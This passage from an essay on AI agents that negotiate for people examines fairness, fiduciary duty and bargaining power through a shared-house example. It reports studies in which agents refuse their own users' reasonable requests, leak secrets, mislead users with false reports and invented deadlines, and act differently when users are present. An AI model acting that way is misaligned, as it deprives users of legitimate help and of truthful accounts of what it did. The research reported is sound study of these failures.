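An agent can also let its user down without any plan by the company behind it. Language models learn to help whoever is talking to them, and during a negotiation that is often the other side. Li and Shi built a test of this called *PrincipalBench*, in which the agent has private instructions from its user and another AI tries to extract information or concessions. The agent can fail by:

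- revealing a secret, such as the lowest price its user would accept
- giving way on price under pressure
- hinting that its user is eager to sell
- putting a secret into an email or advertisement
- mishandling information about someone else, such as a witness
- refusing a reasonable request from its own user

The last item prevents an agent from getting a perfect score by refusing everything. For example, an agent fails if it treats its user's own notes as confidential when she asks for a summary of them.

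Li and Shi compared 13 models on 36 of the benchmark's 75 scenarios. Newer versions have since replaced most of those models. Nine models failed their users in 5.5% to 19.5% of conversations, and one failed in 46%. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54% to 75%, almost always because they refused too much. Together, they missed legitimate instructions in 67% of conversations and leaked secrets in only 3%.

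Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for agents to follow. One is to decline without giving details, since "I can't discuss that" reveals less than a refusal that mentions someone's medical history. The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but made no clear difference to the nine better models as a group. They made all three overcautious models worse, and GPT-5-mini's failure rate rose from 44% to 76%.

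The rules also led agents to mistake their own users for opponents. This happened nine times in 12 scenarios designed to provoke it. Labeling each message to show whether its reader was the user or a third party reduced the count to three. Chloe's agent should therefore always be told whether it is talking to Chloe or to Ana's agent, which is easy to arrange.

Reducing leaks and refusals together was harder. Training small models to imitate a better-behaved model reduced one problem but worsened the other, and neither reinforcement learning nor more training data helped. Li and Shi compare this with Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus. Anthropic included practice in business and in resisting hostile agents in Opus 4.7's training, and found that this practice had contributed to dishonesty. Opus 4.8, trained without it, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

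Li and Shi regard the trade-off as a structural limit. That goes further than their evidence, since their training experiments used models with only 8 billion parameters. Their tests also used scripted AI opponents, and a determined human might well get more out of an agent. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind.

### Agents that mislead their own users

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether users can control an agent by staying involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations between two agents, using seven games and eight models. In some negotiations, the agent only received a description of its user's preferences. In others, it could consult a simulated user, who had to approve the final deal but couldn't see what the agents said to each other.

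| User's involvement | Change in the user's payout | Games in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Answers questions at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Always gives a neutral reply, such as "I'll leave it to you" | -0.3% | 8.6% |

Agents with an active user generally opened with more ambitious offers and conceded in smaller steps. The largest gains came in games about a single price or a sum of money, where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. An active user made no significant difference in two games about dividing several kinds of items, where the players could create value by trading. Only one side had a user present, so the advantage might largely disappear if Ana, Ben and Chloe all supervised their agents.

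Agents most often misled users by giving them false or incomplete reports, which happened in 13% of games. In one game, an agent urged its user to accept a deal, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. In 2.5% of games, agents put false time pressure on their users. One said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Another agent promised to make a counter-offer but accepted the offer instead, then blamed "the system".

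Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50% of games, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. These figures don't show that users make agents less honest, because an agent without a user present has no user to mislead. But agents also treated the other side worse when a user was present. They gave it false information, invented deadlines or proposed terms outside the negotiation in 5.5% of games, compared with 2.6% without a user. Longer negotiations accounted for about a third of the difference. Agents also presented a user's flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17% of games with a user present, compared with 3% without.

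This behaviour barely correlated with payouts, so a user can't detect it from the quality of the deal. Chloe's right to refuse protects her little if her agent falsely tells her that Ana has made a final offer. She needs access to the agents' conversation, or another program that compares that conversation with what her agent told her. Pan and colleagues used an AI judge to find the misbehaviour, which suggests such a program is feasible. Real users may react differently from simulated ones, for instance by asking to see the offer.

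### Duties to several people

The law already requires some experts whose clients can't easily check their work, such as lawyers and trustees, to be loyal to the people they act for. These experts are called *fiduciaries*. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued, on the blog Balkinization (2014) among other places, that companies that collect sensitive information about their users should have similar duties. These *information fiduciaries* would have to keep the information confidential, handle it with care and not use it against users. They might also have to disclose how they use it.

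Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that this would divide the loyalties of companies such as Facebook. Directors already have to serve shareholders, who benefit when users spend too much time on the site or give up their privacy. Khan and Pozen expect duties to users to give way to shareholders' interests in practice, and they expect the label to distract from stronger measures such as breaking companies up. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* lists further criticisms, including that the proposed duties are vague and may not work for platforms with huge numbers of users.

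In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021) replies that Khan and Pozen confuse a company with its directors. The duties Balkin proposes would bind the company, while the directors' duties are to the company and its shareholders. If the law required the company to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to make sure it obeyed. Asset managers such as BlackRock already have duties to their customers, while their directors answer to shareholders.

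But Tuch accepts that a fiduciary can face a real conflict when serving two clients with competing interests. A central AI is always in this position. Ana does best under X and Chloe does best under Z, so it can't give both of them the single-minded loyalty that a lawyer gives a client. Trustees are a better model, and *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020) applies that analogy to online platforms. A trustee with several beneficiaries has to treat them impartially. A central AI could owe each user confidentiality, a careful effort to understand them, and a decision made by the announced rule without favouritism. Chloe could then sue if the AI leaked her figures or ignored her, but not just because she lost.

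The conflict is milder if users can refuse the result. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* studies an AI that hears both sides of a deal in confidence and suggests changes, which take effect only if both sides accept. The paper argues that Khan and Pozen's objection is weaker here because the AI serves two people in one transaction and doesn't make money from their information. If a company offered this service for profit, it would be harder to trust that it didn't make money from users' information.

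Giving everyone their own agent removes the conflict only if the agents are independent. A company that sold agents to both Ana and Chloe would owe loyalty to each while they bargained against each other. Large financial firms have the same problem with rival clients, and they try to manage it with barriers that stop one team from seeing another's files. With similar barriers, neither agent could read the other's instructions, and no one could tell Chloe's agent to go easy on Ana because Ana pays for the premium version.

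## Who gains and who loses

Somebody can be treated badly even when the agents are loyal and the operator is honest. A central AI that adds up the users' figures puts the pump by Chloe's window, and so do agents that can arrange payments. The total gain is 50 euros either way. The central AI leaves Chloe 20 euros a month worse off than she would be with no pump. The agents get her 36.67 euros in compensation, which leaves her 16.67 euros better off.

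A central AI could also order these payments, but they don't change the sum, so an AI that considers only the sum has no reason to order them.

Losses may even out over many decisions if the housemates' disagreements vary, with Chloe losing over the pump but winning over the thermostat. But if Ana and Ben usually want the same things and Chloe wants something else, she will keep losing. When agents bargain, her right to refuse protects her in every decision, but only from ending up below the baseline.

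### Who holds the right at the start

Suppose the lease already lets Ana build X without asking anyone. Chloe would pay up to 28 euros a month to have Y instead, and Ben would pay up to 2, but Ana would need at least 36 to agree. She would need at least 50 to agree to Z, which is worth only 30 to Chloe. Neither switch is worth enough to the others to cover what Ana would need, so X goes ahead and Chloe gets nothing.

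| Arrangement | Option | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must consent, payments allowed | X | 16.67 | 16.67 | 16.67 | 0 |
| Everyone must consent, no payments | Y | 24 | 12 | 8 | -30 |
| Ana has the right, with or without payments | X | 60 | 10 | -20 | 0 |
| Central AI that maximises the housemates' total | X | 60 | 10 | -20 | 0 |

When payments are possible, Ana's right only moves money between people, giving her 43.33 euros more a month, mostly at Chloe's expense. Without payments, the right changes the decision from Y to X, and Chloe loses 20 euros instead of gaining 8. Dev is better off, because Y would have cost Dev 30 euros. The four people together gain 50 euros under X and 14 under Y, so the more unequal result has the larger total in this case.

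For Chloe, a central AI that maximises the total is no better than a lease that favours Ana.

Krier accepts that the starting rights affect more than who pays. A poor farmer might sell a rich factory the right to pollute for very little because the farmer needs cash now. People also tend to demand much more to give up a right than they would pay to get it (the *endowment effect*). Suppose Chloe would pay 20 euros to avoid X but would want 30 to give up a quiet window. If X needs her consent, its total falls to 40 and the agents choose Y, which totals 44. If Ana has the right instead, X still happens.

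Chloe's agent could treat the extra 10 euros as a bias and bargain as if her loss were 20 euros. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct people this way or represent them as they are.

### What willingness to pay measures

A person's *willingness to pay* is the most they would pay for something. It depends on both how much they want the thing and how much money they have. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) models a planner who sees only willingness to pay and can't tell whether a high amount reflects strong desire or high income. An extra euro matters less to a richer person, so if the people who would pay more also tend to be richer, the planner should give each euro of their gains less weight.

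In *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) collected 735 estimates from 396 studies that had asked people what they would pay for natural benefits such as forests and clean water. Willingness to pay rose by about 6% (margin of error about 5% to 7%) for each 10% increase in income. This result comes from comparing average incomes and average answers across surveys, so it is only a rough guide to how two housemates would differ.

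At that rate, doubling someone's income raises their willingness to pay by about half. If Chloe earned twice as much, her loss under X might be 30 euros instead of 20, and her gain under Y 12 instead of 8. The total would fall to 40 for X and rise to 48 for Y. A central AI counting in euros would then move the pump away from her window, even though she would dislike the noise no more than before.

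Bargaining also preserves inequality because the Nash solution divides gains over the baseline, regardless of how much people had to begin with. If Ana has 5,000 euros a month and Chloe has 1,000, an equal split of the surplus makes each of them 16.67 euros richer and leaves the gap between them at 4,000.

### Standards for a fair division

One standard is that everyone gains equally. Z meets it without payments, because each housemate gains 10 euros. X meets it if the housemates share its surplus equally. Like the sum and the worst-off rule, this standard requires comparing one person's gain with another's.

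A division has *no envy* if nobody would rather have someone else's share. This test works well for dividing a cake but poorly for a shared decision. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) illustrates this with a couple choosing a restaurant. Alice may dislike the food, but she would gain nothing by changing places with Bob, because she would still be eating the same food. The test makes more sense in the house, because the housemates have different bedrooms, and under X Chloe might well prefer Ana's.

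*Proportionality* asks that each of *n* people get at least 1/*n* of what they would get if they could decide alone. In the house, without payments, that means a third of each person's best figure:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option | 60 | 12 | 10 |
| A third of that | 20 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Gain under Y | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Gain under Z | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The unequal option, Y, gives everyone their proportional share, but the equal option, Z, fails the proportionality test because it gives Ana only half of hers. Proportionality compares each person's result only with their own best result, so it doesn't matter whether a euro means more to Chloe than to Ana.

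Guaranteeing everyone a proportional share can still leave some people with very little. Suppose a town of 100 people divides a budget between two parks. Sixty residents care only about the north park and forty only about the south park, and each person's benefit grows in proportion to the money their park gets. A proportional share is then a hundredth of the benefit a person would get by deciding alone. Spending 99% of the budget on the north park and 1% on the south park would give every resident at least that much.

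*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) therefore uses a stronger standard, the *core*, which also protects groups. A group that makes up 40% of the people has a claim to 40% of the influence. An outcome *x* is in the core if no group *S* can find an alternative *y* for which

(|*S*| / *n*) × *vᵢ*(*y*) ≥ *vᵢ*(*x*)

for every member *i*, with at least one member strictly better off. Here |*S*| is the size of the group and *vᵢ* is the value to person *i*. The forty residents could all choose to spend everything on the south park, and 40% of that benefit is far more than they get from 1% of the budget. The core therefore requires at least 40% for the south park, and by the same reasoning at least 60% for the north.

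An AI that maximised the town's total benefit would give everything to the north park, while one that maximised the Nash product would choose the 60–40 split. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) reviews a general result that covers this case. When a group can divide a budget or choose by lottery, and the options bring people benefits of this simple kind, maximising the Nash product always gives an outcome in the core.

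Cookson and colleagues show that the core doesn't work for harms such as landfills and motorways. The core is based on what a group could do with its share of the influence, but a group choosing where to put a landfill can put it next to somebody else. The Nash product doesn't work either. Suppose a town has to divide 10 units of harm between two districts. If it minimizes the product of the two districts' harms, it will put all the harm on one of them, because 10 × 0 is less than 5 × 5.

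Researchers have proposed two new versions of the core for harms, and a rule that satisfies one of them in every case they consider. But the rule lacks some desirable properties that other methods have in simpler cases. There is no settled standard yet for dividing unavoidable harm.

### When one agent is better than another

The examples so far assume that everyone's agent bargains equally well. In December 2025, Anthropic used its Project Deal marketplace to test what happens when some agents bargain better than others. Each participant's agent had $100 to spend, and the agents traded in four runs of the market. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs.

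People represented by the stronger model, Opus, got better terms than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Opus users also made about two more deals each. In one case, the same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Anthropic notes that the price differences may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus was also better at spotting good opportunities.

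The participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

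The participants could see the results of all four runs when they made this comparison, which nobody can do in a real market. Still, 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. They were also volunteers from the company that makes both models. They were trading things they wanted to get rid of, and may have cared little about a few dollars.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, one agent bought goods for a shop and the other sold them for a supplier. The agents had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low.

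Both agents had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. The three weakest models still accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle three and none for the strongest three. Nearly all the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, older models that don't reason before they answer. In most cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A separate program that checks the profit on every contract could catch these mistakes.

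A stronger model also took a larger share of the gain from a weaker one made by the same company. GPT-5.2 kept about 65% when selling to GPT-5-mini and 52% when buying from it. But between companies, the stronger model did not reliably get the larger share. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% when it sold to the other two. So the results of Project Deal, where both models came from Anthropic, may not hold when Ana and Chloe buy agents from different companies.

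*TERMS-Bench* (2026) also found large differences among the 13 models it tested. An agent's results depended two to eight times more on its model than on the kind of opponent it faced. Some models lost out by settling quickly. As a seller making the first offer, Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds with a surplus score of 0.55, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and scored at least 0.75.

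The instructions can matter as much as the model. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for how much it lost by waiting another round, and told both agents both numbers. Buyers got 71% of the gain when they were much more patient than the seller and 40% when they were much less patient. Users can choose this number regardless of how urgently they want a deal. People who know this could do better than others with the same agent, although in a real negotiation the other side might not believe the number. In Project Deal, simply telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly improve prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices those sellers had wanted from the start.

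### Individuals against companies

The essay *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a loyal agent for every person would not stop people from gradually losing influence to larger organisations, because companies and governments will have agents too.

One essay gives the example of a person who sues a large company. The company can already hire better lawyers, but both sides rely on human brains, so the person has some chance of outsmarting it. If the company can afford far more computing power for its AI, that chance may disappear. Limiting everyone to equally capable agents might not be enough, because a company's agents can share everything they know and work towards one goal, while the agents of a thousand customers serve people who want different things. The essay concludes that individual agents help a little, but that people also need a state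 committed to protecting their power.

One reader replied that agents whose users share values could coordinate much better than people do now. Krier's coalition of residents against a polluting factory depends on such coordination, but each agent would still have an incentive to let others pay. The argument about computing power is harder to judge because, although stronger models often got better terms in the experiments above, no experiment pitted one person's agent against a company with thousands of agents.

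*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of inequality: whether people have access to an agent at all, how good it is, and how many agents they have. Someone with many agents can try many approaches at once, but the benefit shrinks if the agents are nearly identical, since they repeat one another's work.

Krier responds to worries about inequality partly by arguing that good agents will become cheap, as phones did. A billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is less reassuring about how many agents each person has, because a billionaire has little use for a thousand phones but could use a thousand agents.

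In the meantime, Krier suggests several ways to provide publicly funded agents. The state could pay for them and let people choose their own provider, as with Sweden's school vouchers. It could also give everyone an allowance of computing power to use as they like, so officials wouldn't have to decide whose needs are essential. He thinks a mixture might work best, with the allowance for personal use and extra support for legal and democratic matters.

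Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, which they call *universal basic agency*. On this view, justice requires that every citizen have a sufficiently good agent, even if some can afford better ones, because such an agent is useful whatever a person's aims are. They leave open whether governments should run such an agent or subsidise private ones. A single public provider could leave people unable to switch and weaken competition.

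*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another proposal, to certify agents so that people can deal only with agents of similar ability. This could work in a marketplace with many sellers, but it would not help Chloe, who can't pick a different housemate to bargain with.

A publicly funded minimum standard for agents looks worthwhile on Liang and Xu's evidence, since the worst mistakes came almost entirely from weak models. It would not equalize bargaining power or change the rights people start with. If the lease lets Ana build X, even a better agent couldn't help Chloe prevent it, because Chloe has nothing to offer that would make Ana give it up.

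### Protecting a minority under a central AI

A central AI doesn't need a minority's consent, so any protection for the minority has to be part of the AI's decision rule. The rule could give some people's gains and losses more weight. Governments already have a procedure for such weighting. Britain's official guide to judging public projects, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), generally starts from market prices but counts the additional benefit of social housing for people on low incomes. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, the new edition encourages officials more strongly than earlier editions did to weight effects on different groups where relevant.

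If Chloe is much poorer than the others, the AI might multiply her figures by a weight *w*:

| Option | Weighted total | With *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 70 − 20*w* | 30 |
| Y | 36 + 8*w* | 52 |
| Z | 20 + 10*w* | 40 |

The AI chooses X if *w* is below about 1.2, Y if it is between 1.2 and 8, and Z if it is higher. The exact weight therefore doesn't matter much here, as long as someone has decided that Chloe's euros should count for noticeably more. But even with a weight of 6, the AI would choose X if it were worth 200 euros to Ana. Weights based on income also don't help a minority that is as rich as everybody else.

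A firmer protection is a floor, such as a rule that nobody may end up worse off than with no pump. If the rule covers only the housemates, the AI chooses Y. If it also covers Dev, only Z satisfies it, and the total gain drops to 30. If the AI can also order payments, it can choose X and make Ana pay Chloe at least 20 euros, which meets the floor and keeps the full gain of 50.

A floor set at the baseline has the same weakness as bargaining, because it protects whatever rights people already have. If Ana's lease allows X, the baseline already includes Chloe's loss. A fixed standard, such as a limit on noise in any bedroom at night, would protect Chloe whatever the lease allowed.

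The AI can also consider many decisions together. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which Alice chooses the restaurant and Bob chooses the film. They studied a procedure in which people take turns, each settling one issue of their choice. It ensures that everyone either gets their proportional share or could reach it if one decision were changed in their favour. But two people might each use their turn to gain one euro at a cost of ten to the other, leaving both nine euros worse off than if neither had done so.

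Maximising the Nash product of everyone's total benefit gives the same guarantee without this waste, though the best combination can be very hard to compute. For the pump and the garage, the AI then chooses X and gives Chloe the garage, which leaves her 15 euros a month ahead without any payment.

Conitzer and colleagues assume that, at worst, a decision brings someone no benefit. If a decision does lasting harm, as a landfill can, winning the next few votes may not make up for it, so people would still need a guaranteed minimum in each decision.

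## Whether people see the process as fair

Chloe could get the result she wanted and still resent how the household reached it. Suppose the pump goes on the roof, her preferred spot, but she first hears about it when the installer arrives. She would be objecting to a lack of *procedural fairness*, the fairness of how the decision was made, rather than of *substantive fairness*, the fairness of who ends up with what.

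### What people look for in a process

Psychologists have studied procedural fairness since the 1970s. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, used this research to list what might lead people to accept an algorithm's decisions as fair. Their list includes:

- *Voice*: people can say what they want and raise concerns at every stage.
- *Reasons*: people know the rule in advance and get an explanation of the result.
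- *Consistency*: the same rule applies to everyone, today and next month.
- *Control over the outcome*: people can appeal against a decision or change it.

Neither arrangement does well on all of these. A central AI can collect everyone's views and apply one rule to every household, but nobody can change its decision unless the operator allows appeals. Users' agents give each person a veto but no common rule, so two households with identical figures may get different deals because one household's agent holds out longer. Chloe's objections also reach Ana only through an agent, which may state them poorly or withhold them as a bargaining tactic.

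A fair process is valuable partly because of its results. If Chloe can correct the AI's figures, the decision will probably be better. But Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people consider a result fairer if they can give their opinion on it, even after the decision is final. The usual explanation is that being heard shows people that the group respects them. People are also more likely to stick to an agreement if they consider the process fair, which would matter in a house where Ana has to pay Chloe every month for years.

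In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) tried to separate the process from the results people expect from it. They asked 1,598 people in the United States about government decisions on where police should search people for weapons, which students a school should admit and where refugees should live. Each participant read about one way of making these decisions and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

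| Who decides | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| An official who uses an algorithm but always does their own analysis too | 5.20 |
| An official without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An official who usually just follows the algorithm | 4.84 |
| An algorithm that nobody can override | 4.64 |

Participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the official, even though they did not expect it to be significantly less accurate. This gap remained when the researchers accounted for each person's expectations about accuracy. But participants rated the top procedure fairer than an official alone largely because they expected it to be more accurate. All the differences are small, and participants were judging descriptions of decisions that did not affect them.

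### Dividing chores by algorithm or by talking

Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, studied people who had to live with the result for an hour. They asked 103 people to imagine that they shared a house and were preparing it for a party. Groups of two to five divided chores such as mopping the floor and washing dishes, then did them in a kitchen laboratory.

In 17 of the groups, people had up to ten minutes to talk it over. In the other 16, everyone privately entered their preferences into Spliddit, a website that divides things by formula. For chores, it asks questions such as how many times someone would wash the dishes to avoid mopping once. It then looks for a division that gives everyone an equal workload by their own figures. Participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7:

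| | Algorithm | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Own chores | 4.76 | 6 |
| The whole group's division | 4 | 6 |

They gave similar ratings again after they had done the chores.

The interviews suggest several reasons for the gap. In an earlier experiment by Lee and Baykal, 55 people used the website Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or the credit for winning a game. About two-thirds thought that a fair division had to be even, whatever people's preferences. Some wanted to give way to a person who cared more, but Spliddit had no way to enter that. Others had trouble turning a dislike into a number, or entered misleading numbers to get what they wanted. But a quarter of the participants valued Spliddit as a go-between that spared them an awkward conversation.

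In the chores experiment, people who talked could adapt the division to their group. One person offered to squeeze the lemons because he had worked in kitchens. About a quarter of the people in these groups said they had compromised for the others. A similar number assumed the others were happy with their chores because they had agreed to them.

Discussion may not seem equally fair to everyone, because some people have more influence in a conversation than others. Lee and Baykal asked participants whether they tended to lead group discussions and how influential they were in groups. The least influential people found the group's division about equally fair with either method, while the most influential rated discussion as much fairer. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it didn't appear in people's ratings of their own chores.

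Discussion may therefore seem fairest to the people who run it. One participant said that taking the lead established her credibility and let her choose the tasks she wanted. Another, who stayed quiet while the others chose, ended up washing the dishes. But Lee and Baykal suspect that influential people often volunteered for unpopular chores, so these people may have cared more about setting the rules than about getting an easy job.

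People in the algorithm groups also could not talk to one another before the decision. They may have disliked having a formula decide, or they may just have wanted to talk first.

### Explaining a decision and letting people change it

In their 2019 experiment, Lee and colleagues added explanations and then a conversation to the Spliddit algorithm. They had 71 people in 23 groups use it to divide snacks and drinks that they could keep. For goods like these, Spliddit searches for the division with the largest product of everyone's gains (the Nash product), so it resembles a small central AI with the same objective. At first, participants rated their own share 5.38 out of 7 on average and the group's division 4.79.

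The researchers then explained the rule step by step and showed a table of what everyone had asked for and received. Explaining the rule was not enough to make people trust the result, but the table changed many people's minds. Some came to see the result as fairer and others as less fair. One woman thought she had received too much and wondered if this was because she was a woman. She saw from the table that the other person had only wanted certain items.

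Other participants thought less of the division after seeing the table. Some who had received their first choice had assumed everyone else had too. Thirty people objected to how unevenly the gains were spread. A few realised they disagreed with the rule itself, including one who would have preferred to narrow the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

The table also led twelve participants to blame any unfairness on the numbers people had entered rather than on the algorithm. They may have been right, but the same belief could help an operator avoid criticism when the algorithm's rule is bad.

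Finally, each person could try out other divisions on a screen, and the group could discuss them and agree on a change. All the groups then considered the division fair, although only 22% changed it. Seventeen participants said they had looked for a better division and found that there wasn't one. Many also learned the reasons behind the numbers. One participant was happy for someone else to have an item after hearing that she wanted it for a flight.

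Lee and colleagues introduced the discussion and the power to change the result at the same time, so their experiment can't show which of them made the division seem fairer. The scores on the screen also made some people reluctant to speak up. In one group, two people agreed that one would give the other an item, but dropped the idea when a third pointed out how much it would lower the giver's score. Seven participants found it hard to say they were unhappy when their own scores looked good. Similarly, if a screen shows Chloe gaining 8 euros a month from option Y, she may struggle to explain that she would feel bad about the noise at Dev's wall.

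Both of these studies compare an algorithm with people talking to each other, so they do not show that people would consider bargaining by AI agents fair. Chloe has a veto, but if the agents settle everything in a few seconds, she doesn't hear why Ana wants the pump by the window or see Ben compromise. Bargaining through agents could therefore feel as impersonal as a formula.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Participants tried several ways of producing a policy on AI safety, including a direct discussion and a process that relied on AI agents. The researchers had predicted that people would rate the discussion higher for procedural fairness, but the two ratings did not differ significantly. However, the participants' discussion partners were AI personas with invented life stories, so the result may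 not apply to Chloe, who would be making a deal with two people she knows.

### Keeping control of an agent

An experiment by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, shows how much control people want over an agent that bargains for them. In groups of three, 243 people played the chip-trading game from Qian and colleagues' experiment. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model:

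- The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- The Coach commented on a move that the player had planned.
- The Delegate moved for the player, who couldn't stop it.

Players could also play any turn without the AI. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the Advisor for another game, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted no AI. One person who chose the Advisor liked having help while keeping "full control".

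But the Delegate was the only kind of help that significantly increased the groups' surplus. Groups without AI had captured about 54% of the largest possible surplus in an earlier experiment, and access to the Delegate added about 8 percentage points. The evidence is fairly weak, because the increase is no longer significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of help.

Players seem to have lost the benefit of the Advisor by skipping or changing its suggestions. Successful offers made with its help created about 20% more joint gain than those players devised alone. But players made almost half their offers without asking it, and they changed 29% of the suggestions they received, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger. They also had less time to consider its advice because the AI took over 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, a delay that didn't hold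 up the Delegate in the same way.

Players who made all their own offers in the Delegate games gained 21.6% more than players in the games without AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's good offers benefited everybody. However, the difference just missed statistical significance even before correction, and good bargainers may have been more likely to make their own offers. Players who didn't use the AI's help in the Advisor games gained no more than players in the games without AI, although about as many of the AI's offers succeeded as in the Delegate games.

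Pan and colleagues found that simulated users got better deals by staying involved, which seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' result. But the Pan study measured what one side gained against an opponent without a user, while the Zhu study measured what a whole group gained. Chloe might get a better deal by supervising her agent, even if the three housemates would gain more in total by leaving their agents alone.

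Zhu and colleagues asked players about satisfaction, effort and which kind of help they preferred, but not about fairness. The results suggest that people would give up some money to keep control over the outcome. However, the players didn't know how good the AI was, and might have trusted it more if they had. They also couldn't tell when another player was using AI, whereas in the house, Ana would know she was dealing with Chloe's agent and might be more suspicious of its offers.

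### Feeling included

AI can also join a conversation between people without deciding anything. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* with 879 people, who helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, groups of three had five minutes to discuss three of the charities by text. Each person then proposed a division, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

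The first experiment compared facilitators from three AI companies. The second, with 675 people, compared two styles of facilitator with no facilitator. One summarised what people had said, and the other asked questions when it detected a problem, such as a group agreeing without giving reasons.

Neither style significantly increased agreement, which was already high. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, especially those who cared most about how the groups divided the money. Many explained that the facilitator had made the discussion more inclusive, for instance by making sure that everyone was heard. The other measures do not support this:

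| | No facilitator | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages written by the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in how much they wrote | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

The last row shows the variance in the number of messages from each person in a group, which would be zero if everyone wrote equally often. This hardly changed with a facilitator. People's ratings of how well they had been heard, collected straight after each round, were no higher with a facilitator either. People mentioned feeling included only when they explained which facilitator they preferred. How fair a process feels to people can therefore depend on how and when researchers ask them.

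The facilitators also affected where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators made some extreme proposals seem more acceptable by repeating them. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs replication before anyone relies on the exact figures.

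No group could have noticed the shift, because each group discussed each charity only once. Finding it required comparing many groups, much like auditing a central AI's decisions. There was no correct amount to give, so the shift was not necessarily unfair. But a household would find it just as hard to notice that a supposedly neutral AI kept bringing the conversation back to Ana's favourite option.

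### What the ratings can measure

People's ratings are the natural way to find out whether they accept a process, and acceptance is valuable in itself. A low rating can also point to a mistake that would otherwise go unnoticed. If Chloe calls a decision unfair, the AI may have misunderstood her, or she may care about something its table leaves out.

High fairness ratings are much weaker evidence, particularly about who gained what. In *Project Deal*, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent rated theirs. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) reports an experiment where people received shares that met different standards of fair division and said whether they found them acceptable. Their answers differed between the smallest share and the others, but not reliably among the others. People may notice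 when they get very little and miss more moderate unfairness.

High ratings are also poor evidence that everyone had equal influence. The discussion groups in the chores experiment rated their divisions 6 out of 7 on average, even though some members had chosen first and others had taken what was left. The household's ratings would not include Dev's opinion.

Ratings become even less reliable if an operator tries to raise them. Lee and colleagues warn that an operator who learns that explanations upset the people who got least could treat those people better or stop showing them the explanation. Either response might raise the ratings, so telling them apart requires checking what Chloe received and whether her objections could have changed the decision.

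## Arrangements that combine a central AI with bargaining

A central AI can force a bad result on Chloe, while bargaining agents can fail to agree and leave the house without a pump. In several designs, a central system does part of the work and people or their agents keep some power to refuse. These designs differ mainly in who makes the proposal, who can refuse it and what happens after a refusal.

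| Design | Who proposes | Who can refuse | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator before a deal | A neutral AI | Every party | The baseline |
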